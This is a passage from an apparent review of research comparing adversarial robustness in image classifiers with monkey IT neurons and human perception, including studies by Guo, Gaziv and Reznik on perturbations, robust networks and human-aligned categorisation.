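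3. They showed the monkey the clean and perturbed images for 100 milliseconds each, and counted spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each image appeared.
4. They retrained the model on these recordings and repeated the process with new images the next day.

As the model improved, the attack became more effective: the effect of a perturbation with an L2 budget of 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. This budget is small. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so turning a single black pixel white would be a change of about 1.73. In a separate test, people judging whether an image had a perturbation of this size were right 51% of the time, which is about chance.

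Units in an ordinary ResNet50 were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites, as the usual view of primate vision would predict. But units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The comparison also favoured the monkey. The team attacked the networks with full access to their gradients but had to attack the neurons through an imperfect model, and a better model could only increase the neurons' measured sensitivity.

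The attacks could also override a site's apparent preferences, such as one site's weak response to dogs. On average, a budget slightly above 2.5 was enough to make an image from a site's least preferred category produce as strong a response as one from its most preferred category. With a budget of 10, such images drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories. The altered images usually did not look like those preferred categories.

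The evidence comes from one monkey and a few sites. The spike counts stop at 170 milliseconds, so they would not include any later correction by feedback. Still, by this measure, adversarial training already produces units as stable as these neurons without needing brain data.

Despite this finding, the monkey might still identify the objects correctly. Suppose a decision depends on the average activity of 1,000 neurons. An attack that moves only one neuron, by a full standard deviation, shifts the average by 0.001 standard deviations. An attack that moves every neuron by 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction shifts the average by 0.1. The robustness of individual neurons therefore does not determine the robustness of behaviour. Guo and colleagues attacked each site separately and did not ask the monkey to identify anything. They suggest that either primate behaviour is less robust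 than it seems, or the brain corrects the errors by combining many neurons or in a later area.

### Perturbations found through robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested human behaviour with images made by attacking ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet50 networks. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and then chose among nine kinds of animal. The largest perturbation allowed in the main comparisons had an L2 norm of 30, or about 20/255 per pixel value if spread evenly. Random perturbations up to this size leave people's answers stable.

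Perturbations from the ordinary network barely affected people either. But when the perturbations came from a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3, and had a budget of 30 themselves, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Testing with only the ordinary network would have made people seem almost immune.

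People were still more robust than the networks. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to make people err as often as a second adversarially trained network, which was not used to create the attack. But that network had the same design and training method as the one that was used, so the perturbations were probably better suited to it than to a brain. The twofold difference may therefore overstate people's advantage.

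The effect hardly changed when viewing time varied between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Longer viewing should have helped if feedback gradually corrected for the attack, so this is evidence against slow correction, at least for these perturbations. It doesn't rule out fast correction, because without a mask even a picture shown for 100 milliseconds leaves time for recurrent processing.

It is less clear that these people made mistakes. Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. An attacker with a budget of 30 could therefore replace about (30/130)², or 5%, of one photograph with part of another. In an image 224 pixels wide, that patch would be about 52 pixels wide, which is larger than a CIFAR-10 picture. Guo and colleagues had made a similar objection to the 2018 experiment, whose budget they convert to an L2 norm of 48.7. They argue that above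 a norm of 20, an attacker can fool people without using a model, simply by pasting in an object.

Gaziv and colleagues did include a simpler comparison, blending the photograph with one of the target animal while keeping the change within the same budget. This had no effect up to a budget of 30, so the changes produced using the robust network were much more efficient. But if most people looking at the altered picture of a dog see a frog, it is debatable whether the picture still shows a dog. Human judgement is the standard for deciding that a network is wrong, and there is no equally clear standard for deciding that most people are.

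The results therefore weaken the premise but do not overturn it. Some perturbations within a budget of 30 do affect people, but nobody has shown that people confidently misname objects after the tiny changes that reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero.

### Robust networks that disagree with people

If perturbations from robust networks also work on people, those networks might divide images into categories much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), using four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255.

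They searched for pictures that two classifiers confidently labeled differently, such as one that the first labeled a lion and the second a race car. They made these pictures by adjusting the inputs of an image generator rather than starting from photographs. Their search method used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect the result. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' labels for 1,008 of the pictures, with ten people judging each one.

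Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed.

The average near 50% is not very informative. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched each choice, and the average over all four had to be 50%. A single classifier could still have matched people's choices nearly every time while the others scored lower. Reznik and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that a classifier with human-like judgements would have scored about 86%, but none of the four scored far above the others.

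Stronger evidence of a general mismatch comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree detectably more often with participants.

This is consistent with the earlier experiments. Adversarial training keeps a network's answer stable within a small distance of the training photographs, but does little to determine where the boundaries between categories lie further away. A robust network can therefore share enough features with human vision to produce effective attacks on people, yet still classify many unusual pictures differently from people. Agreement with human judgements and resistance to small perturbations need separate tests.

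People also had an advantage in this experiment, because the search targeted the classifiers and nobody could target an individual participant. Reznik and colleagues note that each person may have weaknesses of their own that only a direct attack would reveal. Attackers can't access the brain's gradients, which protects people in practice whether or not their vision is robust. An artificial copy of the same circuits would lose that protection, since anyone with its weights could compute the gradients.
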